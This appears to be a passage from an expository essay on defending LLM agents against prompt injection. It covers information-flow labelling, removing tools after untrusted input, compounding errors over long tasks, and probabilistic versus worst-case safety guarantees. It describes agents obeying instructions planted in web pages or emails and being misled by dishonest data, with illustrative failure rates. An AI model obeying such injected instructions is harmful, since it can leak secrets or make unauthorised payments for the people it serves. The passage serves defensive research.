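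Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its source. Anything the program computes from an untrusted value inherits the label, and a sensitive tool, such as one that makes bank transfers, can refuse labelled values. They proved that untrusted text can't influence results that lack its label, except by affecting whether the program finishes. If a programmer deliberately marks some untrusted data as trusted, secrets still stay protected, even when an attacker chooses all the untrusted input. The proofs are computer-checked and allow for the model's random sampling. On a standard set of banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. (The theorem limits which data can influence which results, a narrower promise than resisting every attack.)

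A cruder rule is to take tools away. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers an agent that, as soon as it reads untrusted text, permanently loses every tool an injected instruction could use. Dongol compares it with an agent that has the same plan and monitoring but whose model never obeys such text, and proves, again with a computer check, that every leak in the first agent also occurs in the second. The proof assumes that each injection is a single tool call, which excludes attacks that need several, and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. An agent that has lost its tools resembles a robot in the core of its safe set, because no later text can restore the tools, just as no permitted disturbance can push the robot out.

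Restricting sources also leaves gaps. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent must read outside data to make decisions, so the data can mislead it without containing any instruction. An agent choosing a hotel has to rely on reviews, for example, and some reviews are dishonest. When a chatbot's own user is the attacker, there is no separate untrusted source to restrict. Restricting sources also doesn't stop random sampling from producing a bad output for a trusted request.

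### How agents bring outside noise back

The comparison with a noisy control system works better for agents than for single answers. In Bhargava and colleagues' formal description, outside text and sampled tokens join the same growing input, so both can affect everything that follows.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation to control how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy had fallen somewhat by then even with an error-free history, so the length of the text was part of the cause. Models trained to reason before answering were not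 affected by earlier mistakes. The experiment shows how one bad draw can make later failures more likely, but the task was arithmetic, so it doesn't show that harmful behavior spreads in the same way.

If mistakes didn't affect one another and the model never corrected them, long tasks would follow the exit formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues show that, in this simple case, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. Errors that lead to more errors shorten those runs. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can keep going for longer, much as a controller steers a robot back towards the centre.

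Outside text, such as a hostile email, adds a disturbance that the operator doesn't generate. Some agents also keep text from one request to the next. *SPA* (2026) presents a defense for these agents and describes attacks that take effect only on a later request.

Chance and attack can combine to cause a single failure. Suppose an agent's searches lead it to a page with a planted instruction in 2% of tasks, and it obeys the instruction 30% of the time. Each task then has a 0.6% chance of failing this way, and the chance of at least one failure over 200 independent tasks is 70%. Turning off sampling would make the agent's response to each set of search results repeatable, but the results would still vary from task to task.

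An important part of the original analogy therefore holds for agents, because the disturbance comes from the world, the operator can't set it to zero, and its effects carry over from step to step. If every task has at least a fixed chance of failing because of outside text, the exit argument applies again, even at temperature zero.

In this version, the chance of failure depends on how much hostile text is in circulation, how often the agent reads it and which tools the agent has, not on the softmax floor. It can rise quickly, because people who find an instruction that works can copy it to thousands of pages. It can also fall to zero for a particular action if the agent loses the tool that action requires, so that kind of failure is not inevitable.

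### Two forms of safety claim

For sampling noise, a developer can claim a probability over random draws. The developer has to state the distribution of prompts, the decoding setting and the number of answers the claim covers. For example, a developer might claim that if requests resemble last month's and the temperature is 1, the chance of any harmful answer among the next million is at most 5%. When the evidence comes from samples, the claim also needs a confidence level, because a lucky sample could make the model look safer than it is. Mestres and colleagues call such a claim a "double" probability guarantee.

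For adversarial inputs, the claim has to cover every prompt in a stated set X:

p(x) ≤ δ for every x in X

If an attacker can make n fresh attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. Tests on a sample of prompts can refute such a claim but can't prove it. A proof is more realistic when the claim concerns an agent's permissions rather than the meaning of its text.

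A bank that uses an agent to pay invoices might need both forms. It could prove that no text in an invoice can make the agent pay an account the customer hasn't approved. It could then estimate from ordinary invoices how often the agent pays the wrong amount to an approved account.
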